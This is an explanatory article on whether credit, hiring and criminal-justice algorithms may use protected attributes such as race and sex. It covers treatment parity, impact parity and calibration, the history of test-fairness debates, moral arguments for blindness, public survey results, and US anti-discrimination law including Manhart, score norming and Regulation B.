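# Whether algorithms may use protected attributes: treatment parity and group-conditional decisions

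## What it means for a classifier to use a protected attribute

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or a treatment. Many countries restrict decisions based on characteristics such as race, sex, age, religion and disability, which lawyers call protected attributes. Anyone who builds a decision model therefore has to decide whether it may use these attributes. People who agree that discrimination is wrong give opposite answers. Some hold that equal treatment means deciding as if the attribute were unknown. Others reply that a model without it will predict badly for some groups, or will leave existing gaps between groups unchanged. The question is difficult partly because "using" an attribute can mean several things.

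### Estimate, then compare with a cutoff

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Most of the classifiers in this dispute work in two steps, which *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) sets out in standard notation. Each person has features *x*, such as income, debts and years of credit history, and an outcome *y*, which equals 1 if the person repays and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm uses past cases to produce a function p̂(*x*), which estimates the probability that *y* = 1. The lender then sets the decision *d* to 1 (approve) if p̂(*x*) is greater than a cutoff *t*, and to 0 (refuse) otherwise.

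The best cutoff depends on what the lender wants. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $4,000. A loan to someone who repays with probability *p* brings in 1,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.8. A lender who wanted only to maximize correct predictions would put the cutoff at 0.5.

A woman with a moderate income, six years of credit history and a late payment applies for a loan. The model's estimate from those features is 78%, and the lender refuses her because its cutoff is 80%. Her sex, written *z*, could have entered this process at four points.

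A lender can use a protected attribute to check its decisions after making them. It records every applicant's sex in a separate file and compares approval rates for men and women at the end of the year. The comparison does not reverse any individual applicant's refusal. This is the least contentious use under US law, since, as Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out, companies and governments routinely collect demographic information without raising any particular legal concern.

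The sex of past borrowers could also affect the model through training-only use, in which engineers use it to build the model but remove the sex column before the model goes into service. They might penalise the learning algorithm whenever approval rates for men and women differ. The penalty changes the weights on the remaining features, so the same application might now come out at 81%.

Or the model could take her sex as an input when it makes the prediction. If women with her record have repaid more often than men with the same record, her estimated chance of repaying might rise to 83% while that of a man with an identical file drops to 74%, so she gets the loan and he does not.

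The lender could instead leave her estimate at 78% and change the cutoff to, for example, 77% for women and 82% for men. Group-specific thresholds like these change who gets a loan without changing any applicant's estimate.

A decision is group-conditional if it depends on the person's group through the prediction, the cutoff, or both. A model that does not receive the attribute when it makes a prediction is attribute-blind, even if its builders had access to the attribute throughout development.

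### Treatment parity and impact parity

Two technical conditions organise most of the argument. Treatment parity requires that the decision rule not take the protected attribute as an input, so that two people who differ only in that attribute get the same decision:

*d*(*x*, *z*) = *d*(*x*, *z′*) for every *x* and every pair of values *z* and *z′*.

After-the-fact checks and training-only use both satisfy it. Sex as a model input breaks it, and so do separate cutoffs.

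Impact parity requires that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates:

P(*d* = 1 | *z* = *a*) = P(*d* = 1 | *z* = *b*).

Approval rates are rarely exactly equal across groups, so researchers usually measure how far apart they are. If *q*ₐ is the approval rate of the better-off group and *q*ᵦ that of the worse-off one, they report either the difference *q*ₐ − *q*ᵦ or the ratio *q*ᵦ/*q*ₐ. An old rule of thumb in US employment enforcement is that the ratio should be at least 80%.

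An auditor can test for treatment parity by reading the rule. Impact parity also depends on who applies, so the same rule can satisfy impact parity in one town and violate it in another. In an invented example, a thousand men and a thousand women apply to a lender that knows only whether each applicant's credit history is long or short. Men and women with the same length of credit history repay equally often.

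| Credit history | Share who repay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 600 | 300 |
| Short | 70% | 400 | 700 |

With the cutoff at 80%, the lender approves everyone with a long history and nobody else. It does not use an applicant's sex, so treatment parity holds. But 60% of the men and 30% of the women get loans, a ratio of 50%, so impact parity fails badly.

To equalise the approval rates at 60%, the lender could approve 300 more women, drawn by lot from those with short credit histories. This would violate treatment parity, because a man with a short history has no chance in that lottery. Each extra loan also loses $500 on average, which would cut the expected profit from $450,000 to $300,000. Some rules satisfy both conditions, but they are useless to the lender. With these numbers, the attribute-blind rules that equalise approval rates are exactly those that ignore credit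 history: approve everyone, approve no one, or draw lots among all the applicants.

The gap has two possible sources. One is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. Here 82% of the men and 76% of the women would repay, so even a lender who approved exactly the people who will repay would approve the two groups at different rates. The other source is the features. Suppose instead that 76% of each group would repay. The men's files are detailed enough to separate the 60% of men who have a 90% chance of repaying from the 40% who have a 55% chance. The women's files have so little detail that the lender predicts a 76% chance for every woman. The lender then approves 60% of the men and none of the women, although the two groups repay at the same rate.

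The same thing happens with real records. Lipton and colleagues used a public dataset of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as a feature. The classifier predicted high incomes for 25% of the men and 8% of the women. Most of that gap was already in the data, where women earned more than $50,000 at about 36% of the men's rate. The classifier predicted high incomes for women at 31% of the men's rate, so it widened the gap a little.

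### Calibration within groups

Neither parity condition is about whether the estimates are right. Calibration within groups is. It holds when, among the people in a group to whom a model assigns a 30% risk of default, about 30% do default, and likewise at every other level of risk and in every group. In symbols, with p̂ now the estimate for each person,

P(*y* = 1 | p̂ = *s*, *z*) = *s* for every score *s* and every group *z*.

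The lender in the table meets this condition, because a long history means a 90% chance of repayment for both men and women. The condition would fail if women with short histories repaid 75% of the time and men with short histories 65%. A model that uses only the length of the history would have to give everyone with a short history the same estimate, about 71%, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. Adding sex to the model would correct both errors, but it would violate treatment parity.

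A model can be perfectly calibrated for a group without distinguishing between its members. The thin-file model that assigned every woman 76% was perfectly calibrated for women, but it did not distinguish reliable borrowers from unreliable ones.

### The legal terms, and why they are different

US law has two concepts that sound like the two parities. One of them, disparate treatment, means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, either openly or through a deliberately chosen proxy, which is a permitted feature that carries information about the attribute. According to a guide for machine-learning researchers from the Stanford AI Lab, an employee can prove it by comparing herself with "similarly situated" colleagues. If a company dismisses a Black employee charged with theft but only suspends White employees charged with the same offence, the difference suggests that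 race was the reason unless the company can give another. The employee can then try to show that the company's reason is a pretext. A difference in treatment can support an inference of motive even without a confession, and statistics can strengthen that inference. The guide's example is an experiment in which Datta and colleagues set up 1,000 fresh web browsers, randomly labelled them male or female in Google's ad settings and sent them all to the same employment sites. An advertisement about changing careers appeared 1,816 times to the "men" and 311 times to the "women".

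Disparate impact is the wrong of using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. It does not require a discriminatory motive. The US Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, which extended the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination to practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it. Even then, the complainant may win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm.

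Many computer scientists borrowed these legal names for the technical conditions. Lipton and colleagues refuse to, because a rule can satisfy a parity condition and still break the law that inspired the condition. Suppose the other features reveal a person's group completely, so that *z* = *g*(*x*) for some known function *g*. Then any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that discriminates openly can be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which makes identical decisions without taking *z* as an input. The rewritten rule satisfies treatment parity, but a court ought to find it no less suspect than the original. Lipton and colleagues concede that such complete overlap is unusual. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a cruder version, in which a lending algorithm ignores race and turns down applicants who attended a particular high school.

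Impact parity and disparate impact also differ. Unequal approval rates violate impact parity whatever their cause, whereas disparate impact also depends on whether the practice is justified. Lawyers dispute whether every breach of treatment parity amounts to disparate treatment. Someone who uses one term for both assumes that it does, without arguing for it.

### The same quarrel over tests, 1966 to 1976

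The same questions arose earlier about testing. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted Americans to ask whether the tests used to sort students and job applicants were now illegal, and psychologists spent a decade trying to define a fair test. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace that work in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* and find that it contains most of the definitions of fairness that machine-learning researchers arrived at again after 2011.

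T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, proposed that a test is biased for members of a group if predictions from it are consistently too high or too low for them. She added that such bias may suggest unfairness, particularly when the predictions are too low. A test without this bias is close to calibrated within groups. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little sign of bias. Later and larger studies found that predictions from the SAT were higher than the grades Black students actually earned. A college that corrected this error by adding race to its formula would have lowered its predictions for Black applicants, so using race does not always help minority applicants.

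Robert Thorndike objected that accurate prediction was not enough. He considered a procedure fair if it selected people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed, using different cutoffs if necessary. The lender in the table does not meet this criterion. It approves 600 men when 820 would repay, a ratio of 73%, and 300 women when 760 would repay, a ratio of 39%. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria can both hold only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. Better statistics could not remove this conflict, and by the mid-1970s several of the psychologists involved were writing that choosing between the definitions meant choosing between values.

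John Hunter and Frank Schmidt made those values explicit in 1976 by naming three ethical positions, which they considered incompatible. Each corresponds to a different version of the two-step classifier. The last column shows how each applies to the woman whose file came out at 78%.

| Position | Decision rule | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified individualism: use whatever predicts, race and sex included | p̂(*x*, *z*) > *t* | Approved, 83% against 80% |
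| Qualified individualism: never use group membership, even if it predicts | p̂(*x*) > *t* | Refused, 78% against 80% |
| Quotas: give each group its share | p̂(*x*) > *t*_z, with cutoffs that fill the shares | Approved, 78% against 77% |

Unqualified individualism is still the argument for using a protected attribute to predict accurately, and it is more common in practice than in published work. Starr (2023), who criticizes the view, finds it in medicine, where many fields use diagnostic algorithms that explicitly adjust for race, and in the courts, which accept race- and sex-specific actuarial tables when they calculate damages for injury.

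Qualified individualism is treatment parity held as a principle. Legal scholars call it anti-classification, the view that equality forbids sorting people by protected attributes for any purpose. Its most powerful current adherents are in the US federal government. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission argued when it gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026 that such claims effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. The Education Department had rescinded its own disparate-impact rule two weeks earlier (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

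Strict quotas fix each group's share in advance, based on a value judgment about what is fair. A research report from the testing organisation ACT gives the example of a rule that half of those selected must be women. Governments and companies still use quotas. *Quotas and affirmative action* (Morgenroth and Ryan, 2018) reviews many studies in which quotas and other affirmative-action policies raised the number of women in political office and on company boards. Few people now propose fixed shares for a lending or hiring algorithm. The closest current proposal is to use the attribute to narrow gaps between groups, which campaigners such as Lee (2023), in *Race Aware Algorithms*, advocate as race-aware policy. This proposal rests on anti-subordination, the view that equality forbids practices that keep disadvantaged groups down and may permit sorting people in ways that help those groups.

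## The moral case for ignoring group membership

Anti-classification and anti-subordination agree about the worst cases, such as segregated schools, which sorted children by race and also marked Black children as inferior. They begin to disagree over affirmative action, according to Driver (2024) in *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*. For instance, the University of Michigan once gave applicants from under-represented minorities an automatic 20 points towards the 100 that guaranteed admission. Under anti-classification, this is wrong whatever the university hoped to achieve, but under anti-subordination it may be permissible.

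The founding statement of anti-subordination is a 1976 article by the legal scholar Owen Fiss on the Equal Protection Clause, which guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws" under the US Constitution. Fiss read the clause as a ban on state practices that worsen or prolong "the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group", and wanted among other things to stop judges from striking down the first affirmative-action programmes. Balkin and Siegel (2003), in *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, trace the school of thought that grew from the article. Its members hold that people cannot be equal citizens in a deeply stratified society, so the law has to reform the institutions that keep some groups in a lower position. Balkin and Siegel also suggest that judges who used the language of anti-classification were often worried about unequal status as well.

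The two views differ over who can complain. Under anti-classification, a white applicant who loses a place because of race suffers the same kind of wrong as a Black applicant who does. Moreau explains in *Faces of Inequality* that this follows even if the decision does not lower the white applicant's social status. Treatment parity is also symmetrical, since it forbids rules that favour women as well as rules that favour men. A moral argument for it therefore has to show why it does not matter which group a rule favours, and several of the best-known arguments have trouble doing so.

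### Judging people as individuals

The simplest argument is that race and sex are irrelevant to whether someone deserves a loan or a college place. This argument works well against prejudice, but not against the lender whose estimate for the same woman rose from 78% to 83% when the model took her sex into account. Her sex was relevant there in the sense that it improved the prediction.

Defenders of treatment parity usually appeal to individuality. They argue that each person has a right to be judged on her own conduct and abilities, and that a model that uses her sex violates this right, even when its predictions are accurate, because they depend partly on what other women have done. The US Supreme Court has often said that the government must treat citizens as individuals and not as "simply components of a racial, religious, sexual or national class", a phrase that goes back to *Manhart*,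 a 1978 case about pensions.

But the 78% also comes from other people, since it means that about 78% of past applicants with files like hers repaid their loans. Removing the sex column only changes which people the model compares her with, and the new comparison group is larger and less like her.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), using the regulation of pit bulls as one example. Even a town that tests every dog instead of banning a breed relies on a generalisation, because it has to assume that dogs which fail the test are more likely to bite. *Differences That Make a Difference* likewise treats statistical profiling as a universal feature of human thought that is not wrong in itself, although even an accurate profile can burden people unreasonably.

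The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines treating someone as an individual as using "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" about her. On this definition, a lender that has her sex on file and knows that it improves the estimate of her credit risk, but leaves it out, treats her less as an individual than one that uses it.

In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen quote and reject this definition. They agree with Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher at Harvard, that it reduces a particular kind of disrespect to ordinary carelessness with evidence. Misjudging a stranger because of her race seems to wrong her in a way that misreading a bank statement does not.

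Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) tries to explain that wrong by distinguishing two senses of "treating people as individuals". In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case, as a good football manager does when setting each player's training. In the thick sense, it means respecting a person's individuality, which matters because people shape their own lives. A decision-maker shows this respect by taking proper account of the choices through which a person has made herself who she is. An admissions officer who throws away an application after reading only the name fails to do this.

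But respect of this kind never requires anyone to ignore a true and relevant fact, and it can even require attention to race. Where schools or employers are biased, the same record may reflect more effort or talent in a Black applicant than in a white one, and a reader who does not know the applicant's race will misjudge the choices behind that record. Eidelson therefore takes the Court's usual premise seriously but concludes that it does not support the Court's rule.

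Munch and Knudsen object to this account because wrongly locking someone up disrespects her autonomy but does not obviously ignore her individuality. They propose that individuality is about agency, a person's capacity to act on her own beliefs, desires and intentions. In their example, Parker, a head of admissions, rejects Muhammad because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. In their view, Parker goes wrong by judging Muhammad on his race without also using evidence about him as an agent.

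Under all three accounts, Parker, who barely looked at the CV, acted wrongly. But none clearly implies that a lender acts wrongly if it reads the whole file and adds sex as one more feature. The individuality argument is a good reason not to decide by group membership alone, but that rule is much weaker than treatment parity.

### What is special about race and sex

If every prediction relies on comparisons with other people, defenders of treatment parity need to explain why comparison by race is worse than comparison by length of credit history. Moreau offers a historical answer, arguing that the traits on most legal lists of protected attributes are those by which societies have denied groups power and authority, held them in contempt and overlooked their needs. Credit history, by contrast, has not been the basis of a caste system. Lippert-Rasmussen similarly ties discrimination to socially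 salient groups, meaning those in which membership affects how people treat one another in many areas of life.

Race and sex are also usually visible. Most strangers can guess them from a face or a voice, and Parker needed only a name. Only people with access to a credit report can see a late payment, and in the United States it normally drops off the report after seven years. Visibility matters less when a computer makes the decision, because it can read a hidden trait from a database as easily as a visible one.

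Many decision-makers can use the same trait, so the disadvantages it brings accumulate, whereas a quirk in one lender's credit formula loses an applicant only one loan. Suppose that a secure start in adult life takes five favourable decisions: a college place, a job, a flat, insurance and a mortgage. Men have a 90% chance at each stage and women an 80% chance, because each institution uses sex in an accurate model. If the stages are independent, 59% of men and only 33% of women get through all five, although each institution produces a gap of just ten percentage points.

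These answers explain why race and sex deserve more suspicion than other features, but they explain less well why the rule should protect all groups equally. The history and the accumulated harms are those of particular groups, so they give a Black applicant a strong complaint against a model that lowers her score, but a white applicant only a weak one. Someone who relies on these answers is therefore close to accepting Fiss's position.

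### Paying for a trait nobody chose

Another argument is that it is unfair for people to lose out because of something they could not control. Nobody chooses their race or sex, so a model that uses either one is unfair to the people it makes worse off as a result. Eric Holder applied a version of this argument to criminal justice as US Attorney General, warning that sentences based on "static factors and immutable characteristics" could make unjust disparities worse.

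The argument that decisions should ignore group membership because people do not choose it is too broad as it stands. People also do not choose their intelligence, their parents' wealth or a childhood illness, and few want employers to ignore ability. The argument leaves out religion, which people can change but the law still protects. It does not favour the attribute-blind model either, because that model can deny a woman a loan by pooling her with men who repay less often, and she did not choose their repayment record.

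Moreau better explains what is troubling here. Dutee Chand, an Indian sprinter, has naturally high testosterone. The world athletics federation suspended her from women's events when she refused to lower it, although it did not regulate the more than 200 genetic variations that may also help an athlete. Chand won a two-year suspension of the rules in 2015. In Moreau's reading, she seemed to mind most that she had to consider other people's ideas about her gender when deciding where to live, which friends to see and how often to call her parents. Moreau says Chand had lost deliberative freedom, the freedom to shape one's life without treating other people's assumptions about a trait as a burden.

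This explains why it matters that a trait like sex follows a person everywhere, whether or not she chose it. A woman who knows that insurers, employers and banks all score her as a woman has to plan around what they assume about women. But Moreau does not think that people always have a right to this freedom, and counts its denial as only one of three ways in which discrimination fails to treat people as equals. The others are unfairly subordinating someone and leaving her without a basic good that she needs to be, and be seen as, an equal in her society. On Moreau's account, classification can cause these wrongs, but neutral rules can cause all three as well, so ignoring the attribute does not guarantee that people will escape them. For example, a step at a shop door keeps out a customer in a wheelchair although no one has classified him. Moreau also argues that both open and indirect discrimination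 can sometimes be justified, even though they wrong someone.

### Stigma

Official sorting may also do harm through the message it sends. Proponents of this view argue that when a bank or a court scores people by race, it tells everyone that race is a guide to a person's worth or reliability. People who absorb that message think less of the lower-scoring group and become more used to thinking in racial terms. Proponents conclude that institutions should not sort people by group.

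Many people have made this argument about policies meant to help, and Driver collects examples from across the political spectrum. Justice William O. Douglas, a liberal, wrote in 1974 that racial preferences put "a stamp of inferiority" on minority students, and Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, has repeatedly written of a "badge of inferiority". In 1979 Derrick Bell, one of the most prominent Black legal scholars of the time, complained that affirmative action surrounded minority applicants with "a cloud of suspected incompetency". Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that even well-meant racial entitlements preserve the way of thinking that produced slavery. A related fear is that sorting people into groups sets those groups against each other. *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* (Siegel, 2011) finds this fear in the opinions of swing Justices, who sometimes voted for race-conscious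 remedies and sometimes against them.

Fiss accepted that a policy that lowered the status of Black people would be unconstitutional, but doubted that anyone believed law-school preferences did so. Driver does not think the courts should have ended affirmative action, but thinks Fiss dismissed this concern far too quickly. People did believe that the preferences lowered Black people's status, which supports Driver's criticism.

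The philosopher Deborah Hellman has a more exact theory of when sorting people insults them. As Moreau describes it, discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone, which requires both expressing that they are worth less than others and having the power to put them down. An employee who spits at her boss expresses this but lacks the power. By this standard, an insurer that charges young men more for car insurance probably does not demean them, because few people take the surcharge to mean that men are inferior. A bank that lowered applicants' scores for being Black would very likely demean them. Since only some uses of a protected attribute are wrong under Hellman's theory, it does not support a general ban. Moreau thinks the theory is also too narrow, because a step at a shop door keeps out a customer who uses a wheelchair, whatever anyone takes the step to mean.

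Treatment parity needs a symmetrical argument, and Eidelson offers one. Some acts, such as failing to make eye contact, are disrespectful only because people in a given society take them that way. If Americans generally regard being sorted by race as an insult, the government has a reason not to do it, even for a good purpose and even if nothing else is wrong with it. But conventions change, and Eidelson thinks this one stands in the way of valuable policies. He argues that judges who enforce it should do so with regret, and should stop comparing affirmative action to apartheid because the comparison strengthens the convention. His argument depends on what people think, which researchers have studied by asking them.

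### What the public thinks

Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, tested how firmly people object to race and gender as model inputs. In July 2020 they recruited 1,009 people, a sample representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, for a survey about software that estimates how much danger a defendant would pose if released before trial. Half the participants considered race and half considered gender, and each chose between a tool that used the attribute and one that did not.

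Among the 126 people who received no other information, 90% of those asked about race preferred the blind tool, and 76% preferred it strongly. Of those asked about gender, 65% preferred the blind tool.

Another 120 people first read a short passage giving some experts' case for using the attribute. The passage on race said that police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go. It argued that three earlier arrests therefore suggest less danger in a Black man than in a white man, and that a race-blind tool overestimates the risk from Black defendants. The passage on gender said that a blind tool overestimates the risk from women, who commit less violent crime. Nyarko and colleagues scored the answers from −3, a strong preference for the blind tool, to 3, a strong preference for the tool that uses the attribute. After the passages, the average was close to zero. The change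 was clear for race (*p* < 0.001) and only just statistically significant for gender (*p* = 0.048).

Another 613 people saw invented results instead. The blind tool always released half of each group. The tool that used race or gender released between 30% and 70% of Black or female defendants, and the share of white or male defendants released fell as that share rose. Support for using the attribute rose with the share of Black or female defendants released, although for race it never reached the level that the written passage produced. People told that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants answered almost exactly like those told nothing. Most people seem to assume from the start that a model that uses race will be harsher on Black defendants.

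Nyarko and colleagues also gave a shorter version to 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, whose answers shifted by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that many people value blindness as a way to protect disadvantaged groups and would give it up where it hurts those groups.

The experiment supports this only in part. The passages covered accuracy as well as outcomes, described the blind tool as discriminatory and included no opposing view. Many of those who then chose the race-specific tool said it would predict better, and hardly any said they wanted more Black defendants released. Participants received no information about the effect on public safety. The survey also took place only weeks after mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when many Americans were thinking about biased arrests. And an average near zero means that people were divided rather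 than supportive.

Two earlier surveys that Nyarko and colleagues describe fit the same pattern. In 2016 Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 online workers whether it was fair to use race to predict a defendant's risk. Only 21% said yes, but 42% did when told to suppose it made the predictions more accurate. For gender the figure rose from 26% to 55%. Harrison and colleagues (2020) found stronger support for ignoring race. Their respondents generally preferred a race-blind model even if it led to unequal accuracy or bail rates across races, and divided evenly only when the alternative made false positives equally common across races.

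Many people do object to using race as an input, but two paragraphs of explanation can weaken their objection considerably. This is awkward for Eidelson's version of the stigma argument.

### Distrust, and a rule that anyone can check

The remaining arguments are that it is safer to deny officials any power to use protected attributes, even in cases where they would use it well. Governments that sort people by race have nearly always offered a respectable reason. Outsiders often cannot tell a good reason from a pretext, and the people harmed by a mistake tend to have little power to correct it.

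This argument draws much of its force from history. In *Korematsu* (1944) the US Supreme Court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from their homes as a wartime necessity, a decision it has since repudiated. Driver notes that in both *Korematsu* and *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, the Court claimed in effect that the policy did not subordinate anyone. This is awkward for followers of Fiss, because a principle that permits sorting people by group unless it subordinates them depends on the judgment of the people who decide what subordination is. The legal scholar Roosevelt counts scepticism towards racial classification among the principles that make up the Court's anti-classification approach.

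Distrust also explains the rule's symmetry, which is hard to explain with the other arguments. If nobody can reliably separate helpful sorting from harmful sorting, it makes sense to forbid both. But breaking such a rule doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. As Eidelson notes, arguments of this kind treat colourblindness as a precaution, which forbids some acts that would otherwise be unobjectionable. A white applicant who sues over a well-designed policy is then enforcing a useful safeguard, and may have no personal grievance.

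As a precaution, a bright-line rule against using group membership is attractive mainly because people can tell whether anyone has broken it. An auditor can check whether a model receives sex as an input. To enforce anti-subordination, someone has to decide which groups count as disadvantaged, how much help they should get and when it should stop. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, favour anti-subordination but concede that a group-blind rule is easy to understand and has broad political appeal.

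They also argue that the rule is less simple than it seems, because proxies for group membership may remain in the data. An institution can also obey the rule while the inequality moves elsewhere. After *Brown v. Board of Education* ended legal segregation in public schools, white families in the South set up private ones, and many districts that merged their schools dismissed Black teachers. Keswani and Celis fear that passing an audit will make a harmful use of prediction look respectable.

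Software weakens the case for distrust in one respect, because an analyst can build a model with and without the protected attribute and compare the results on past cases. Nobody can rerun a judge's decision without the judge knowing the defendant's race. Nyarko and colleagues propose making this comparison before a tool goes into use, and choosing the version with the attribute only if it benefits the protected group. They accept that ending the taboo on using such attributes could help people disguise deliberate discrimination, so they suggest excluding the attribute by default and requiring strong evidence to include it. Such a rule would be nearly as easy to check as a complete ban, but officials would again have to judge when sorting people by race does more good than harm.

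## The argument that US law forbids it

Even if a narrow exception of that kind were morally sound, many American employers and lenders would break the law by using it. Different laws cover jobs, credit, housing and the government's own decisions, and they leave gaps. For example, no federal law stops a car insurer from charging young men more than young women. People who argue that US law forbids group-conditional decisions therefore make their case area by area. In the areas that Congress and the Supreme Court have dealt with, they find much the same rule, which is that a decision-maker may not treat someone differently because of race or sex, even when doing so would be accurate or would help a disadvantaged group.

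### Jobs: accuracy is not a defence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on discrimination at work. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Congress amended the law in 1991 so that an employee can establish a violation by showing that the attribute was "a motivating factor" for a practice, even if the employer had other motives. An employer therefore can't defeat a claim just by showing that sex was one of its hiring model's two hundred inputs. If switching an applicant's sex from female to male changes the model's recommendation, the employer will struggle to deny that sex was a factor.

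The employer also cannot defend its use of the attribute by arguing that the model needs it to work well. Business necessity can excuse a neutral test that harms one group, but the statute rules it out as a defence to intentional discrimination. The statute makes an exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but the exception does not cover race.

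The leading case on accurate statistics is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made each woman pay about 15% more into its pension plan than a man on the same salary, because women live longer than men on average. Nobody disputed the mortality figures. The Court still held that the department had discriminated, because Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man.

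Suppose a pension pays $1,000 a month, and men live an average of 15 years after retiring and women 18. Ignoring interest, the average man's pension costs $180,000 and the average woman's $216,000. Charging women 20% more covers each group's costs, but a woman who dies ten years after retiring has paid extra for years she did not live. With equal numbers of men and women, a single price of $198,000 avoids this surcharge but charges each man $18,000 more than the average cost for men.

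The department argued that a single price would be unfair to men. The Court answered that good risks always subsidise bad ones in insurance, and that Congress had not created a defence for discrimination that reflects real differences in cost. It added that a plan with equal contributions would not be unlawful merely because it burdened men more as a group. In effect, the Court chose treatment parity over a more accurate price.

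The Court asked whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for her sex. The answer does not depend on how many other features the employer used. This weakens the argument that the ruling doesn't cover richer models because the department had used sex alone, without considering smoking or how long people's parents had lived.

### The federal test scored within racial groups

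*Manhart* concerned a practice that cost women money, whereas the adjustment by group in the government's own employment test was meant to help.

For decades the US Employment Service, which oversaw local job centres, used the General Aptitude Test Battery to help decide which applicants to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than white applicants, so referring the top scorers first would have left most of them out. In the 1980s the service promoted a system that converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). If a raw score of 300 beat 80% of Black test-takers but only 40% of those who were neither Black nor Hispanic, a Black applicant with 300 would be listed at 80 and a white applicant with the same score at 40. Referring everyone above the 70th percentile then has the same effect as setting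 a different raw cutoff for each group.

In 1986 the Justice Department challenged the practice, which the Labor Department had adopted. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1989 report on the test, attributes the departments' complete disagreement partly to a sharp change in the Justice Department's view of the law in 1981, when a new administration took office. William Bradford Reynolds, then head of its Civil Rights Division, held that every racial classification is presumptively unconstitutional, whether it is meant to help or to harm. Burke Marshall, who had held the same post under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought discrimination works against a people, so a remedy has to reach beyond the individuals who can prove they suffered from it. The chapter also traces the split between the departments to a similar division among the public.

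The council's committee recommended keeping a form of score adjustment because the test predicted job performance only modestly, and using it with a single cutoff would turn away a larger share of capable Black workers than of capable white ones. This reason had little to do with either man's theory, but Thorndike had made much the same objection to single cutoffs in 1971.

Congress instead banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after opponents of a new civil rights bill cited the test as proof that the bill would lead to quotas. Under the Act, employers choosing people for jobs or promotions may not "adjust the scores" of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

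For anyone building a hiring model, this is the most direct prohibition in US law. It explicitly covers group-specific thresholds and makes no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group or correct an error in the test. It does not mention age or disability, and an employer could dispute whether software that ranks CVs is a "test". Courts have also allowed limited differences by sex. The FBI's fitness test required 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees, and a man who managed 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could set different minimums if they demanded the same level of fitness from both sexes. That reasoning rests on physical differences between men and women, so it does not support separate cutoffs by race.

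### Credit, and the exception for age

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally prohibited discrimination against loan applicants on the basis of sex or marital status. Since 1976 it has also covered race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. The ban applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", so it covers the interest rate as well as the decision to lend.

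Regulation B, which implements the Act, covers scoring models directly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, reissued the relevant guidance in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age to predict repayment, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable". The woman whose estimate rose from 78% to 83% when the model took account of her sex could not lawfully get a loan on the basis of that higher estimate. A lower cutoff for women would be no safer legally, because it also treats applicants differently by sex.

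Under Regulation B, a statistical credit-scoring model may use an applicant's age but may not count it against anyone aged 62 or over, whom the regulation defines as elderly. If a model gives its highest score for age to people in their fifties, it must give people aged 62 and over at least as much, but it may give a 25-year-old less. A lender that relies on a loan officer's judgment instead of a statistical model can generally consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last.

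Proponents of the legal argument can use this exception to show that Congress knew some protected attributes predict repayment and knew how to let lenders use one of them. Congress allowed lenders to use age, with a safeguard for older applicants, but wrote no similar exception for race or sex.

Lenders may still check their decisions afterwards, and Regulation B lets them do so using some information they are not allowed to consider when judging an application.

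### When the government decides

The Constitution adds further limits when the decision-maker is a government body, such as a court, a police force or a state university. Judges apply strict scrutiny to official uses of race, which requires the government to show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few policies survive this test. The standard for sex is lower and requires a rule that substantially advances an important government aim.

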